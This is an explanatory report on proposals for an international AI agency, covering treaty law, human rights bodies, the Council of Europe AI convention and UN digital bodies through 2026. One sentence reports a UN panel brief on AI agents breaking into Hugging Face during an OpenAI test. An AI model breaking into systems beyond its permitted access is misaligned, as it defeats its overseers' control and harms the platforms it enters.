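# An international agency for AI: existing institutions, proposed models and how one could be founded

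## What an international agency is and what it can be given power to do

An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international organisation, meaning a body that states create, usually by treaty, with its own organs, staff and budget. Researchers have proposed one since at least 2018, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects its members' civilian nuclear sites. Whether states should create one depends a good deal on its form, because "agency" can mean anything from a small office that organises a yearly conference to an inspectorate with the right to enter data centres. People who called for a body in 2023 had different models in mind. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* points out that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted something like CERN, the European laboratory that runs physics experiments,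 while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted something like the IAEA.

States have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that states must now do the same for AI. Nabil doubts that one body could handle autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the gap between rich and poor countries, and would rather add AI work to existing United Nations (UN) bodies. The UN Advisory Body, a group of experts that reported to the Secretary-General in 2024, found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers.

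UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in November 2026 to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Such a framework need not include an agency. Guterres is about to leave office, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

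### What the agency would govern, and why borders matter

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce the numbers through training, in which a program processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

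Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, perform about 10^25 operations in thirty days. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it from chips and hours before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is only a proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

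Anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it to another country, and once a developer has published the file, no government can recall the copies. A company can also keep the file at home and sell access over the internet to customers in countries where it has no office. But AI chips come from very few places, and Taiwan makes most of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats this as a complication because of Taiwan's delicate political position.

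One country's rules therefore reach only part of what affects its people. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), led by Chinese and British researchers, makes the same argument. It cites two counts, though both are weaker evidence than the way files, services and chips move across borders. Recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but the monitor that counts them works from news reports, so some of the rise is presumably due to press attention. The EU's cybersecurity agency counted 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024, but these include ordinary hacking, and only 322 of them (about 3%) hit more than one EU state.

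The same mobility also makes an agency harder to run. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Chips are a partial exception because they are physical objects with few makers, which is why so many proposals start from training compute.

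### The legal forms

The legal form settles who can found an agency, who pays for it and to whom it answers.

A specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization, is an independent organisation tied to the UN by an agreement. States first create the organisation by treaty. Under Article 57 of the UN Charter, its field must be "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related". The organisation then concludes an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly approves it. (The United Nations' *The Constitutional Background* reproduces the articles.) The agency has its own leadership and budget. According to the UN, its money comes from both assessed contributions, which members owe, and voluntary ones. The General Assembly may examine an agency's administrative budget but can only recommend changes to it.

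A related organisation works with the UN without being a specialised agency, and the IAEA is the best-known case. Like a specialised agency, the IAEA has its own founding treaty and an agreement with the UN, but its reporting line is different. According to a United Nations chart of the system, the IAEA reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly, while the Economic and Social Council coordinates the specialised agencies. The reason to choose this form for an AI body concerned mainly with security would be direct access to the Security Council.

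The General Assembly can also create a subsidiary organ by resolution, without a new treaty, under Article 22 of the United Nations Charter. It created UNICEF, the children's fund, this way in 1946. Each state has one vote, and a simple majority is enough for most decisions, though budgets and other important questions need two thirds. This process is quick by diplomatic standards. However, the Assembly can make recommendations to states but has very little power to bind them, and it cannot give an organ authority over states that it lacks itself.

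A treaty body is a committee or secretariat that states create through a treaty to oversee its application. For example, the Committee on the Rights of the Child reviews reports from the governments that have joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and its remit covers only those governments.

An informal club has no founding treaty. The Group of Seven (G7), for example, is a set of rich democracies whose leaders meet every year, with no charter or permanent staff. Governments can start a club with a joint statement and invite whomever they like. Countries outside the club have no say in its decisions, which becomes a problem when members want them to follow its rules.

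### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Specialised agencies, related organisations and treaty bodies all rest on treaties, which take time to make. Negotiators first settle the text. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), two thirds of the states present and voting at a conference can adopt the text, unless they agree on a different majority.

Governments then sign. If a treaty requires ratification, as most large ones do, a signature does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes a signature as a sign of willingness to continue. But signing does legally oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

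Ratification, which comes after signature, is the step by which a state accepts the treaty as binding. The time between the two lets a government win approval at home, usually from its parliament, and pass any laws the treaty requires. Many signed treaties remain unratified. A state may also try to join with a reservation, a statement that a certain provision will not apply to it. If the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation's competent organ normally has to accept the reservation.

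Even a ratified treaty has no force until it meets the conditions set out in its own text, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. Usually a set number of states must ratify. Drafters sometimes require particular states to be among them, so that no state takes on duties while a rival stays out, but this also gives each named state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, names 44 such states and is still not in force. The organisation in Vienna that would police it is still formally a preparatory commission. An AI treaty that required the United States and China to ratify could be held up in the same way. Without that requirement, it could take effect without the countries that build most frontier models.

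Another concern is how long a treaty can take to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Frontier AI will keep changing during a delay of ten years, or even two.

Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, and they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It creates no duties for states that have not consented. It also does not ordinarily bind companies, and most developers of frontier AI are companies, so governments have to pass the duties on through national law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on the subject, works this way. According to *Governance by Design* (2026), the convention's crucial limitation is that it places obligations on states and not on platforms or AI agents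 (software that carries out tasks on its own).

Soft law, which avoids this whole procedure, consists of declarations, principles and codes that states endorse without any legal duty to follow them. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI is an example. States can agree on soft law in months and revise it easily, and they will often accept stronger wording because it is not binding. Some soft law later becomes binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not originally meant to bind anyone, but the United Nations guide cites it as a text whose provisions may since have become binding through custom. Even a binding treaty can have terms so general that a government can comply without changing anything.

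### The ladder of powers

An agency's legal form is a poor guide to its strength, which depends on the powers its members give it. These powers can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest, and members must give up more to grant the stronger ones.

| Power | What the agency does | What members must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Convene | Brings governments together to talk | Delegates and a modest budget |
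| Assess | Gathers experts to summarise the science | Access to evidence, and tolerance of unwelcome findings |
| Set standards | Writes rules or technical norms | Willingness to turn them into national law and practice |
| Monitor | Collects information on what states or companies do | Regular reports, and laws that make companies disclose |
| Verify | Checks whether those declarations are true | Entry for inspectors, or access to records, chips and models |
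| Enforce | Imposes a cost on those who break a rule | Acceptance of penalties in advance, or readiness to impose them on others |

Governments care about the wording of a scientific assessment when policy depends on it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments edit the key text line by line, and scientists can veto any change that departs from the scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) recommends this procedure as a guide. The UN's new scientific panel on AI also produces assessments. Its first thematic brief examined how AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face during a test by OpenAI (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026).

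An agency's standards are effective when ignoring them has serious consequences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has no police force, but an airline whose country neglects ICAO's safety standards can lose access to foreign airports. The Advisory Body suggested this arrangement as one model for AI.

The hardest step in expanding an agency's powers is from monitoring to verification. Suppose that a company must declare every training run above some level of compute. A monitoring agency only has to record the declaration, while a verifying agency has to find out whether the number is right and, harder still, whether the company ran something it never declared. For that it needs inspectors on site or trustworthy instruments on the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main international proposals depend on tools, such as compute meters built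 into chips, that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for regulation. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, which in practice pushes any verifying agency towards a treaty.

An international agency can seldom enforce its rules alone. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot compel a state to comply, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that punishment then depends on the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto action against their friends. An informal body can sometimes enforce its standards more effectively. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no founding treaty, but its members review one another and a bad review damages a country's reputation. An agency's designers therefore have to consider its powers separately from its legal form, because a treaty does not guarantee strong powers.

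Agencies also give their members training, equipment and a share in research, which are benefits rather than powers over anyone. These benefits are often the reason a state without frontier AI of its own would accept reporting duties or inspections.

### The agency idea from 2018 to December 2026

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) and Nabil document most of the early calls. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives the date that group began.

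- 2018: Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith propose an international AI organisation.
- 2021: Simon Chesterman proposes an agency on the model of the IAEA.
- May 2023: Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues call for a body like the IAEA.
- June 2023: Guterres backs the idea of an AI agency.
- July 2023: Lewis Ho and colleagues publish four institutional models.
- 26 October 2023: Guterres convenes the Advisory Body.
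- 19 September 2024: the United Nations (2024) releases the Advisory Body's final report.
- 22 September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- July 2025: China proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- August 2025: the General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI.
- July 2026: the dialogue meets for the first time, in Geneva.
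- July 2026: states found WAICO by treaty in Shanghai.
- 23 November 2026: Guterres asks for a global framework on AI risks by the next year.
- 31 December 2026: Guterres's term ends.

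## Taking stock: human rights law and the bodies that apply it to technology

Whether the world needs a new AI agency depends partly on what existing institutions can do. Human rights law applies to AI without amendment. A government that cuts off a pension unfairly breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a program made the decision. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in March 2024, resolving that people keep their human rights online and at every stage in the life of an AI system. But it is hard to find a body that can make a government or a company comply.

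### What the law requires, and of whom

Two treaties from 1966, each with more than 170 parties, contain most of the relevant duties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy (Article 17), so a government needs a legal basis and a good reason to run facial recognition on a crowd. The covenant also protects freedom of expression (Article 19), which governments may restrict only by law and only as far as necessary for purposes such as national security or the rights of others. An automated filter that removes posts on a government's orders has to meet that test. Article 26 guarantees everyone equal protection of the law without discrimination. The second treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, includes a right to social security.

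Article 26 covers more than its wording suggests. In 1987 the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that oversees the civil and political covenant, found that the Netherlands had violated the article by refusing unemployment benefit to a married woman, Ms Zwaan-de Vries, under a condition that did not apply to married men. The covenant contains no right to unemployment benefit, but the Committee reasoned that a state that chooses to pay it cannot discriminate. Software that rates foreign-born claimants as more likely to commit fraud could violate the article for the same reason.

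Like most treaties, both covenants bind states, not companies. But states must also protect people from private parties, so a government may have to regulate a company whose product invades privacy. A state owes these duties mainly to people in its territory or under its jurisdiction, and lawyers disagree about how far it must control what its companies do to people abroad. The United States and China, which build most frontier models, have each ratified only one of the covenants. The United States has ratified the one on civil and political rights, and China the one on economic and social rights.

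The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights deal with companies directly. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They have three pillars:

- **Protect:** states must protect people from abuse by companies, through laws, regulators and courts.
- **Respect:** companies should avoid harming human rights and address any harm they are involved in, even where local law does not require it.
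- **Remedy:** victims should have access to a remedy, through courts or other complaint procedures.

The states' duty to protect restates existing treaty law, while the companies' responsibility to respect is soft law. To meet that responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm that its product could do, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on the result. How much a company should do depends on its involvement. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to repair it. If a customer did the harm and the company is linked to it only through its product, the company should use its influence over the customer but need not help to repair the harm. The seller of a biased AI system therefore has an interest in arguing that it is linked to the harm only through its product.

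### The bodies and their powers

In *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger proposes a new agency and asks three questions about existing initiatives. Do technology companies have to change any practice that violates human rights? Can anyone stop a violation by a state or a company? Can anyone hold that state or company accountable?

The UN Human Rights Council consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. It passes resolutions that are not legally binding, orders studies and appoints independent experts known as special rapporteurs. In July 2023 its resolution on new digital technologies referred explicitly to AI for the first time. The Council called for human rights impact assessments, due diligence, human oversight and effective remedies. It returned to the subject in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025),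 a five-page resolution adopted without a vote. According to UN Web TV, a wide range of countries submitted the draft: South Korea, Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore.

AI has since moved up the agenda. The Council's session that ended in October 2026 focused on the risks and opportunities of AI for human rights, according to a statement from Bern reproduced in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026). *UNGA81* (ISHR, 2026) reports that UN member states adopted a Norwegian-led resolution in November on protecting human rights defenders in the digital age.

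Follow-up is slower. The Council has asked for a study of threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI, for its 67th session, which would fall in early 2028 at the usual three sessions a year (Media Rights Agenda, *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*). The UN is also short of money, and its human rights office judged that it could not deliver some of the work the Council had ordered for 2025 and 2026 (UN Geneva, *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session*, 2025).

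That office, under High Commissioner Volker Türk, investigates abuses, advises governments and carries out the Council's studies. Since 2019 its B-Tech project has worked out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies, and it discusses the results with companies, investors and campaigners. B-Tech can help companies write better due diligence policies, but it cannot compel them to act and does not decide complaints. In September 2026 Türk called for independent verification and common safety limits for AI, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His office has neither the legal powers nor the technical staff to provide them.

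Each of the main UN human rights treaties also has a committee of independent experts, such as the Human Rights Committee. The committees review governments' reports and publish general comments, which explain how a treaty applies to new problems. The Committee on the Rights of the Child published one on the digital environment in 2021. Several committees can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted the procedure. More than a hundred states have accepted it for the civil and political covenant, but only about thirty for the economic and social one. The United States, China and the United Kingdom have accepted neither. A committee's decision on a complaint carries authority but is not legally binding in itself, and governments often fail to act on it.

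UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 members. The Recommendation is not binding, but it goes further than most binding treaties by opposing the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO helps governments apply it through readiness assessments. A government and local experts complete a long questionnaire on the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. An assessment can show a ministry that nobody is responsible for checking the systems it buys, but it does not examine the systems themselves. In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

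The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, comes closest to offering a complaints procedure against companies. Its guidelines for multinational companies include a responsibility to respect human rights, and about fifty governments follow them. Each must run a national contact point, an office that accepts complaints about companies and offers mediation. If mediation fails, the office can publish a statement on the company's conduct.

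In February 2013, for example, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Bahrain had used Gamma International's spyware against activists. Nearly two years later the office found that the company's human rights policies fell short of the guidelines, but it could only recommend changes, not order them. It could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, because it had no power to make the company hand over its records.

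### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, has gone furthest towards binding law. Its Framework Convention on AI is the best available evidence of what states will accept. The negotiations included eleven non-members, among them the United States, Japan and Israel, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry, but not China.

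#### What a party must do

Under the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in English and French, each party must ensure that activities in the life cycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More specifically, it must:

- identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and require testing before first use where appropriate
- make sure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that a system made or substantially influenced, and can complain to an authority
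- seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine
- consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban
- appoint an independent body with enough powers, expertise and money to oversee compliance.

These duties leave states a lot of discretion. A party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it can comply by pointing to laws it already has. It must consider a ban but need not impose one. It owes people a remedy only as far as its other international obligations require one and its legal system allows. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty confirms that the drafters intended to help states apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones.

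#### The choice on private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

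By October 2026 three signatories had filed such declarations. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Because the convention allows other measures, a country that relied only on voluntary commitments from its AI companies could argue that it was complying.

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, has always held that such a treaty should cover private actors. It also proposed tighter limits on the national security exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, and urged member states to recognise, when they ratify the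 convention, that it applies fully to companies.

#### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not apply to national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Those national security activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary police work, as well as systems with both security and civilian uses when they are used for civilian purposes. But it creates no outside body to check whether a government has used the national security exemption honestly.

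The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is less well known but matters more for frontier AI, because a company could train a very capable model and keep it in-house for months without clearly coming under the convention. The parties must share relevant information about risks that arise in research, but the convention gives nobody the right to look for them.

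#### Follow-up and current status

The parties will oversee one another through a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes between parties. It cannot hear complaints from individuals, send inspectors or impose fines. The treaty requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and does not send disputes to a court.

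The convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed in their own names, so this is true only if the EU's signature stands for theirs.

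The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so four more signatories have to ratify, including three members. If they did so in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports could arrive as late as spring 2029. Once the treaty is in effect, China could join only by invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties.

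### Applying the three questions

The table gives answers to Kirchschlaeger's questions for each instrument.

| Instrument | Must companies change anything? | Can anyone stop a violation? | Can anyone hold the violator accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 covenants | Only if national law requires it | National courts can in many countries; UN committees can only ask | UN committees can publish findings against states |
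| UN Guiding Principles | Not legally | No | Only through publicity, or through national law |
| Human Rights Council resolutions | No | No | Other states can apply political pressure |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | No | No; governments report on their own progress |
| OECD guidelines | Not legally | Only if the company agrees | Contact points can publish statements about companies |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Yes, if the party makes the duties binding on them | National authorities can, if the party gives them the power | Parties answer to one another |

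The answers are mostly negative, but the questions cover only direct legal force, which understates the value of soft law. Governments can turn soft law into statutes, as France did in 2017 when it made a version of the Guiding Principles' due diligence binding on its largest companies. Courts can order those companies to comply. In the rows with better answers, protection also depends mostly on national law, so the same treaty can protect people well in one country and hardly at all in another.

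### An example: a lost welfare benefit

Suppose a woman in a European country loses her housing benefit because a fraud-detection system flagged her. The welfare office bought the system from an American company. She suspects it is biased against people born abroad, but she has seen neither her score nor the data behind it. Her country belongs to the Council of Europe, follows the OECD guidelines and accepts complaints under both covenants, so she is better placed to complain than most people in the world.

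**National appeal.** She first appeals to the welfare office and then to a court, which can restore the benefit and order back payments. This may take from a few weeks to a couple of years. Her main problem is getting evidence. PACE's equality committee has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The office itself may not know how the system works if the seller treats the details as a trade secret.

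The Council of Europe's convention would help here if her country were bound by it. Its explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses that states should consider, and confirms that the duties cover companies working under a public contract. The government would have to make sure that she got enough information to contest the decision. It could do that by making disclosure a condition of buying the system, even from a foreign seller.

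If she loses in her national courts, she has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. She can complain only about her government, not the company. The judgment would be binding, and the court could award her compensation. The court tries to deal with cases within three years but often needs longer.

**A UN committee.** She could instead complain to the Human Rights Committee or to the committee for the economic and social covenant. They too can consider only her government's conduct, and they normally refuse a case that another international body is examining. A committee could call on the government to restore her benefit and change its rules, but the case would probably take several years. In urgent cases a committee can ask the government to hold off until the case is decided, as the economic and social committee has done for families facing eviction.

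**A special rapporteur.** Her quickest international option is to write to the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, which she can do without going to court first. The rapporteur can write to both the government and the company to ask for an explanation, but cannot order them to do anything. The UN normally publishes the rapporteur's letter and any reply after 60 days.

She can complain about the company itself to a **national contact point**, which can offer mediation and publish a statement, and aims to finish in roughly a year. It cannot make the company pay her or withdraw the system. The company may also have its own complaints channel, with powers and deadlines that the company sets.

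She could sue the company in the United States, where a court could award damages. But she has no contract with the company, so she would first have to persuade the court that the company owed her a duty. The case could take years and cost far more than the benefit is worth.

She is most likely to get her money back from a court in her own country. But if the company sold the same system to ten countries, a court in one of them cannot make it fix the system in the other nine. No international body on this list can order the company to let the system be examined on behalf of all its users.

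### Is existing law enough?

Some argue that states should apply existing law before they create anything new. A Dutch case supports them, because the court reached its decision without an AI treaty or an AI agency. The Netherlands linked government databases in a system known as SyRI to look for welfare fraud. Campaigners sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty from 1950. The court objected in particular that outsiders could not check how the system worked.

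On this view, the money for a new agency would do more good at the UN human rights office, which cannot afford the work it already has. Governments could also ratify the Council of Europe's convention, accept individual complaints and demand disclosure from their suppliers. All of this would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, which would also be risky because governments that dislike the current standards would have a say in the text.

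The usual reply to "if applied" is that getting the law applied is the problem. The covenants have been in force since 1976, and the countries with the most powerful AI companies have been among the least willing to accept outside complaints. SyRI was a public system in a country with strong courts, and campaigners still needed about two years to stop it. Very few people who lose a benefit have an organisation to sue for them.

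Human rights procedures also work mainly after the harm, when a victim can come forward. Since 2018, however, the Human Rights Committee has interpreted the right to life as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats, even if they have not yet killed anyone. A dangerous AI model could arguably be such a threat, but no UN human rights committee has the staff to test one or the right to enter the building where a company is training it.

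The reply is much stronger for frontier models than for welfare systems. An international inspectorate would do little for the woman in the example, who needs a local judge and the seller's documents. But even if human rights law were better enforced, nobody outside the company and its home government would have a right to examine a frontier model before its release.

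## Taking stock: the United Nations' digital and AI bodies

Human rights bodies mostly act after someone has suffered harm. The UN system also has bodies that deal with technology itself. The oldest, the International Telecommunication Union, was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN.

### The International Telecommunication Union

Twenty European states founded the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Paris in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It became a UN specialised agency after the Second World War. Its 194 member states make its treaties and elect its leaders. More than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations pay to take part in its technical work.

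The ITU's strongest powers concern radio. Its Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that members revise every three or four years, reserve bands of frequencies for uses such as aviation, television and mobile phones. A government that plans a satellite network has to notify the ITU, whose staff check the plan against other countries' networks and enter it in a master register. The entry gives the network a right to protection from interference. The ITU cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter, but most governments comply most of the time because a country that disturbs its neighbours' signals can expect the same in return.

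Most of the ITU's other standards are voluntary. They include H.264, a video compression format that the ITU wrote with two other standards bodies, and the country codes for telephone numbers. Manufacturers follow such standards because their equipment would otherwise not work with anyone else's. AI developers lack this incentive to follow safety standards, because a model works just as well for customers if its developer has skipped a safety test.

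The ITU convenes and sets standards, and for radio it also monitors. Its AI work is limited to convening and voluntary standards. It has run the AI for Good summit since 2017, and in July 2026 it added a commission of about 44 members, which seats heads of state beside executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. That is a traditional ITU concern and has little to do with frontier AI.

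### The Internet Governance Forum and ICANN

Some ITU members wanted it to run the internet. Governments argued about this at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. They left the existing managers in place and asked the Secretary-General to set up a yearly discussion, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

The IGF first met in Athens in 2006. Governments, companies, engineers and campaigners take part on an equal footing, and nobody negotiates a final text. Supporters think people speak more frankly when nothing they say will end up in a treaty. Critics reply that this also gives ministers and chief executives little reason to attend. Convening is the IGF's only function on the ladder, yet it spent nearly twenty years on temporary mandates before the General Assembly made it permanent in the WSIS review, adopted by consensus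 on 17 December 2025.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages part of the internet, is a private non-profit company founded in California in 1998. It coordinates the top level of the system that turns a name such as un.org into the numerical address of a computer. No treaty created it. Governments sit on an advisory committee, but ICANN's board can reject their advice. Its money comes mainly from fees on domain names.

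ICANN nevertheless reaches the top of the ladder in its narrow field. A company that wants to register names under endings such as .com needs a contract with ICANN, which sets rules, audits the company and can end the contract if the company breaks them. ICANN has this power because nearly every computer relies on the same master list of endings. It has been careful about using that power. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru ending from the list, on the ground that punishing states was not part of its mission.

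An AI agency could in principle work the same way if it controlled something that every developer needed, most obviously advanced chips. But engineers built the internet's naming system around a single list from the start, whereas the companies and governments that control chips would have to hand that control to the agency.

### The Dubai conference of 2012

The quarrel over the internet resumed in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. This treaty dated from 1988 and dealt mainly with how telephone companies exchange international calls and bill one another for them. By 2012 much of the world's traffic had moved to the internet, and governments disagreed about whether the treaty should cover the internet too.

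Russia, China and several Arab states wanted to write into the treaty that governments have equal rights to manage the internet, including the names and addresses that ICANN coordinates. European telephone companies wanted to make services such as Google pay for the traffic they generate. The United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty because they feared that governments would use the treaty to justify censorship.

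The final text was much milder than the early proposals and did not mention names and addresses. It contained short articles on network security and on unsolicited bulk messages, and opponents argued that a government cannot filter spam without looking at content. A non-binding resolution on the internet was attached. The ITU usually decides by consensus, but near the end Iran forced a vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunication services. The sentence passed by 77 votes to 33. The United States then announced that it would not sign.

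In Dubai, 89 of the 144 delegations with the right to sign did so, including Russia, China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, India, Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union.

The revised treaty took effect in January 2015 among the states that had accepted it, and the 1988 version still applies to the others. The telephone system kept working much as before because companies had long since settled most of the details in private contracts. ITU expert groups later spent years discussing whether to revise the treaty again but could not agree. In 2016 the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN and passed the role to ICANN's community of companies, engineers and users rather than to the ITU.

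The split in Dubai is a fairly direct warning for an AI treaty. A majority can adopt a text, but it cannot make the minority join, and in Dubai the minority included the country with the largest internet companies. Technology treaties do not always split the membership, though. The governments that disagreed in Dubai still revise the Radio Regulations together, because they all lose if radio signals interfere with each other. In Dubai they were arguing about censorship and control of the internet, where one side's gain was the other's loss.

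### From the Global Digital Compact to the resolution of August 2025

The UN's present AI bodies come from the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not legally binding. It covers digital access, the digital economy, online safety, data and AI. In it, states agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

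Both ideas had appeared in the Advisory Body's report, published three days earlier. The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, which did not include an agency. The status of these recommendations in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 |
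| A policy dialogue, twice a year | It exists, but meets once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | The ITU and two other standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
| A network for building AI skills and capacity | More than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres has proposed one; it has not opened |
| A global framework for AI data | States set up a working group on data governance in general |
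| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The work went to a broader Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which opened in January 2025 |

States were quickest to accept the recommendations that cost them little. The fund, which needs substantial money, is the furthest behind. In July 2026 Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

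The capacity network is growing, but of the countries with the most to teach, only China is taking part. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists the first 14 countries to nominate institutions, which include China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia but no G7 members.

States took eleven months to turn the Compact's two promises into a four-page resolution, which they adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The negotiators had to satisfy groups with different priorities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building and a real part in decisions. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and a role for people outside government.

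The resolution, which the UN published as UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains three limits that matter to anyone who hopes to build on it:

- The panel and the dialogue may deal only with the non-military uses of AI.
- The Secretary-General must find their staff "within existing resources and mandates", with any extra money coming from voluntary gifts that the donors make public.
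- The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027.

### The Scientific Panel

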